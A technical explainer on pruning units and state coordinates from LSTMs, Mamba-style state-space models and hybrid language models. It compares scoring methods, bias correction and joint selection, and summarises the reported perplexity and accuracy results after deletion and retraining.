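Deleting a unit affects the rest of the network in the same way as clamping its output to zero. If the unit's mean activity $\mu_k$ is far from zero, the other units lose a steady input. The correction is to add that input to their biases:

$$b'_j = b_j + W_{jk}\,\mu_k$$

Each output score $j$ likewise gains a constant $V_{jk}\,\mu_k$. An LSTM needs the correction in all four sets of biases and in the next layer. Here $\mu_k$ is the mean of the unit's output, not its cell state. The smaller network then behaves as the original would with unit $k$ clamped to its overall mean.

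The corrected bias adds this constant at every step, so the constant accumulates in any unit that retains part of its past value. The deleted unit's input accumulated in the same way, so if the mean is right, the accumulated amount is also right on average.

If the mean is wrong for new text, the error accumulates as well. The correction is also wrong at the first step, because the initial state is zero and unit $j$ in the original network would have received nothing from unit $k$. A separate mean for each step would avoid this, but it can't go into the bias, which is the same at every step.

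Even a correct mean leaves an error, because the unit's variation is gone. If $v_k$ is the column of outgoing weights and $\sigma_k^2$ the variance of the unit's activity, the expected squared error in what the next layer receives is

$$\lVert v_k\rVert^2\sigma_k^2$$

This expression is also used as a score for choosing units, called FLAP. It gives a low score to a unit that is strongly but steadily active, which makes sense only if the mean is restored. In *Efficient Hybrid Language Model Compression through Group-Aware SSM Pruning*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) compared FLAP with a score based on activity size in Nemotron-H, NVIDIA's hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention. When they cut the feedforward layers from 21,504 units to 8,192, the loss rose from 1.17 to 1.95 with FLAP and to 2.28 with the activity score. When they removed half of the Mamba heads, the loss was higher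 with FLAP (11.21) than with the activity score (9.04).

### Four ways to score a unit

The cheapest score is the size of a unit's weights, which needs no data. A second is how active the unit is on a sample of text. A third estimates how much the loss would change without the unit. The simplest estimate extends the current slope of the loss in a straight line:

$$\Delta L \approx -\sum_t h_{t,k}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{t,k}}$$

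One backward pass gives this estimate for every unit, but the estimate is linear and can be inaccurate for a change as large as deletion. If the loss is $(h-1)^2$ and $h$ is 1, the slope is zero, so the estimate predicts no change in loss, but deleting the unit would raise the loss to 1. Including the curvature gives the correct increase in this example. Tuo and Wang (2025) use a curvature-based score in *SparseSSM*, a pruning method for Mamba.

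The fourth option is to silence the unit and measure the loss. This captures everything the estimate can miss but takes a separate run for each unit. Ameen and Vadera (2026), in *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits*, reduce the computation by measuring on small batches. They mask a neuron, record the change in loss, restore the neuron and update its score. They pick the next neuron to test with an algorithm designed for choosing among slot machines, so promising candidates get more tests. On deep-learning benchmarks, several versions of the method did significantly better than pruning by weight size.

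Menezes and Kyrillidis compared several scores in a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their own score for state coordinate $i$ is

$$S_i^2 = \sum_t h_{t,i}^2\, c_{t,i}^2$$

where $c_{t,i}$ is the weight with which the output reads the coordinate at step $t$. This is the squared error that removing the coordinate alone would cause in the layer's output. They zeroed the lowest-scoring coordinates without retraining. The intact model had a perplexity of 13.17:

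| Coordinates chosen by | Half removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 29.34 | 39.96 |
| Random choice | 17.77 | 30.14 |
| Readout strength alone | 16.16 | 19.83 |
| Activity alone | 14.56 | 16.71 |
| Activity times readout strength | 14.23 | 16.16 |
| Estimated change in loss | 13.94 | 4,255 |

Choosing coordinates by weight size worked worse than choosing them at random because some coordinates with large weights were hardly active, while others with small weights were very active. Scores that use data had some advantage, since the sample and test text came from the same collection.

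Menezes and Kyrillidis say the loss estimate failed because they computed it for the whole network before deleting anything, and deletions in lower layers change what the upper layers receive. Their own method prunes one layer, then runs the sample text again before scoring the next. But gradient-based scores don't always fail this badly. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, removing half of the coordinates by such a score raised perplexity from 18.13 to 12,647 in Menezes and Kyrillidis's test, but only from 29.2 to 34.1 in Nazari and Rusch's. Nazari and Rusch choose channels separately within each head, which may help by preventing any part of the network from losing too much.

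In older state-space models, whose weights don't depend on the input, the score can come straight from the equations. Take a coordinate that keeps a fraction $a$ of its value, with an input weight $b$ and an output weight $c$. A single pulse produces the outputs $cb$, $cba$, $cba^2$ and so on. *AIRE-Prune* (2026) scores the total energy of this response, while Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, use the largest amplification that any input could produce. For one coordinate, before either method adjusts for differences between layers, these are

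$$\frac{(cb)^2}{1-a^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|cb|}{1-a}$$

Energy and maximum amplification can rank coordinates in opposite orders. A slow coordinate with $a = 0.99$ and $cb = 0.1$ has an energy of 0.50 and a maximum amplification of 10. A fast one with $a = 0.5$ and $cb = 1$ has an energy of 1.33 and a maximum amplification of 2. The slow coordinate barely responds to a pulse, but a constant input builds up in it.

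### Two copies of the same signal

All of these scores consider one unit at a time, which can mislead when several units are to go. Suppose that the output is $A + B + 1.2C$. Units $A$ and $B$ always carry the same signal, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $C$ carries an independent signal of the same kind. This is the average squared error after each deletion:

| Deleted | Error at once | Error after refitting the remaining weights |
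|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| A and C | 2.44 | 1.44 |

Someone who wanted to delete two units would pick $A$ and $B$, which have the lowest scores, and would expect an error of 2. The actual error is 4, and no refitting can reduce it because the signal is gone. Deleting $A$ and $C$ is better. If $u$ and $v$ are the contributions of two deleted units, then

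$$\mathbb{E}[(u+v)^2] = \mathbb{E}[u^2] + \mathbb{E}[v^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[uv]$$

and single scores leave out the last term. That term can also be negative. If $B$ had a weight of −1, deleting either copy alone would cause an error of 1, but deleting both would cause none.

Rescoring the units after each deletion helps only if the scores reflect the deletions already made. With $A$ gone, deleting $B$ would add 3 to the error and deleting $C$ would add 1.44, so measuring the error correctly selects $C$. Multiplying activity by readout strength leads to the wrong choice, because $B$ still scores 1. If the experimenter refits the weights before rescoring, $B$'s weight doubles and its score rises to 4.

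Nazari and Rusch also tested a method that selects channels jointly. It looks for a set in which no channel is close to a combination of the others, swapping channels in and out until no single swap improves the set much. In the example, it would keep $C$ and one copy of the duplicated signal.

Joint selection had a modest benefit over a gradient-based score in the small DeltaNet. With three quarters of the channels removed, perplexity was 41.6 with joint selection and 44.9 with the gradient score. The two methods mostly kept the same channels, typically 26 of the 32 in each head. When the sample text came from books instead of web pages, perplexity rose to 53.8 with the gradient score but was nearly unchanged, at 41.5, with joint selection. In a Mamba-2 model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient score did better.

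### LSTMs with fewer units

Wen and colleagues combined scoring, selection and training in one process. They trained an LSTM language model from scratch with an extra penalty on the length of each unit's group of weights $w_k$:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \sum_k \lVert w_k \rVert$$

The penalty pushes each group toward zero with the same force however small its weights become, whereas ordinary weight decay weakens as weights shrink. Groups that contribute little to prediction therefore shrink almost to zero, and a threshold then removes them.

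| Network | Units in the two layers | Weights | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,500 and 1,500 | 66.0 million | 78.57 |
| Trained with the penalty | 373 and 315 | 21.8 million | 78.65 |
| Trained with a weaker penalty | 381 and 535 | 25.2 million | 76.03 |
| Trained at the small size from the start | 373 and 315 | 21.8 million | 85.66 |

The smallest penalized network lost 77% of its units with almost no change in perplexity and ran 10.6 times as fast. Wen and colleagues did not cut these units from the original network, so the result does not mean that 77% of that network's units were idle. The last row suggests that the extra units helped during training, though the finished network did not need them.

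In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the trained network with a penalty on each weight separately. In total, 24% of the units lost all their weights, 504 in the first layer and 220 in the second. Test perplexity was 78.60, although the remaining units could adapt as the others lost their weights.

In a smaller network, a question-answering model whose LSTM layers had 100 units in each direction, every tested reduction lowered accuracy. Cutting one layer to 15 units in one direction and 12 in the other, along with smaller cuts elsewhere, brought the score down from 77.85 to 75.22.

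More recently, in *FAR*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the attention layers of image-recognition transformers with LSTMs that run through the sequence in both directions. To prune the LSTMs, they penalized each unit's weights, deleted the weakest units and fine-tuned the network. This cut the average number of units per LSTM by 40% to 60%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, fell from 73.3% to 72.4% in the smallest model and from 79.7% to 77.5% in the largest.

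### Halving the state of a language model

Researchers have removed up to half of the state in recent state-space and hybrid models at a modest cost, at least on standard tests:

| Model | Removed | Retraining | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older state-space models (Gwak and colleagues) | 33% of states on average | None | – | 0.52% loss |
| Mamba, 370 million parameters (Tuo and Wang) | Half of the state coordinates | None | 14.32 → 18.13 | 47.5% → 46.3% |
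| Mamba-2, 1.3 billion (Menezes and Kyrillidis) | Half of the state coordinates | None | 13.17 → 14.23 | – |
| Mamba-2, 7 billion (Nazari and Rusch) | Half of the state coordinates | None | 14.5 → 16.7 | 64.4% → 59.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet, 1.3 billion (Nazari and Rusch) | Half of the key channels | About 65 million tokens | 16.8 → 16.3 | 59.4% → 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion, hybrid (Nazari and Rusch) | Half of the key channels in recurrent layers | None | 9.0 → 11.6 | 73.3% → 71.4% |
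| Nemotron-H, 8 billion, hybrid (Taghibakhshi and colleagues) | Half of all parameters | 380 billion tokens | – | 66.7% → 64.5% |

The accuracy figures come from different sets of benchmarks, and the perplexities from different test setups, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. Removing units seems to harm larger models less. Menezes and Kyrillidis found that halving the state raised perplexity by 12% in a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, but by 6% in one with 2.7 billion.

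Tuo and Wang are best known for a different result, pruning "50% of SSM weights" without losing accuracy. Those weights are only the parameters that set the decay rates, which Mamba stores as logarithms. Setting a logarithm to zero gives the coordinate a decay parameter of −1, so the coordinate keeps running at a different speed. Average accuracy stayed at 47.5%, but perplexity rose to 19.27, slightly more than when they removed half of the coordinates. A coordinate with the wrong decay rate may do more harm than a missing one because it still contributes to the output.

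The Nemotron-H result is also only partly about recurrent units. Taghibakhshi and colleagues cut the residual stream from 4,096 entries to 3,072 and each feedforward layer from 21,504 units to 12,288, but removed only 16 of the 128 heads in each Mamba layer. They then used distillation, which trains the smaller model to match the original's next-token probabilities. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) trains smaller models nested inside a larger hybrid, to avoid a separate distillation for each size.

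Removing units can damage long-range memory in ways that average scores don't show. After retraining, the halved Gated DeltaNet found an item hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens 61.9% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the intact model. A 20% cut lowered the score to 75.9%. The hybrid Qwen model, also after retraining, still scored 100%, and its score on a broader set of long-text tasks fell from 93.9 to 93.6. Nazari and Rusch did not prune its attention layers, which may explain the difference.

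Nemotron-H lost accuracy on long texts after compression, even though its attention layers were left intact. On the same set of long-text tasks, the compressed model scored 86.3 at 16,000 tokens and 63.6 at 131,000, while the original scored 91.5 and 81.7. The cuts to its other parts may explain some of this loss, since the residual stream also feeds the attention layers.

### Recovery after retraining

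Retraining can restore a network's performance even when the deleted units were clearly in use. Nazari and Rusch's results for Gated DeltaNet show this well, because they measured perplexity both immediately after deleting half of the channels and after retraining. The intact model's perplexity was 16.8:

| Channels chosen by | Right after deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 26.5 | 16.8 |
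| Weight size and input activity | 21.9 | 16.6 |
| Estimated change in loss | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| Joint selection | 17.3 | 16.3 |

The channels chosen by weight size mattered to the original model, since deleting them raised perplexity by more than half. Retraining brought perplexity back to exactly 16.8, so someone who saw only the final score might have concluded that those channels did nothing. When a random half of the channels was deleted instead, the retrained model reached 16.9. If retraining can make up for the loss of almost any half of the channels, recovery can't show which channels the original model was using.

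In the two-copy example, deleting $A$ causes an error of 1, which retraining removes by doubling $B$'s weight. $A$ had supplied half of the signal, and $B$ now supplies all of it. Retraining can also build a new mechanism where no copy existed.

Nemotron-H recovered from an even larger disruption. Its loss rose from 1.17 to 3.69 when Taghibakhshi and colleagues used activity to choose which units to delete, and to 5.85 when they used FLAP. After a brief distillation on 3.8 billion tokens, both versions had the same loss, 1.38.

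The retrained model may also have learned things from its extra training that the intact model did not. Three of the four halved Gated DeltaNets ended with lower perplexity than the intact model, and the compressed Nemotron-H scored 59.8% on a coding test where the original scored 57.3%. A fairer comparison would give the intact model the same extra training.

Which abilities recover also depends on the retraining data. *ShortOPD* (2026) retrained a pruned Qwen transformer on a mixture of math, code and instructions, and restored about two thirds of the original model's score on tasks that require writing an answer. Leaving out the math or code prompts sharply reduced recovery in that subject. The deleted parts were the same each time, so a poor math score after retraining on other subjects does not show that those parts were specialized for math.
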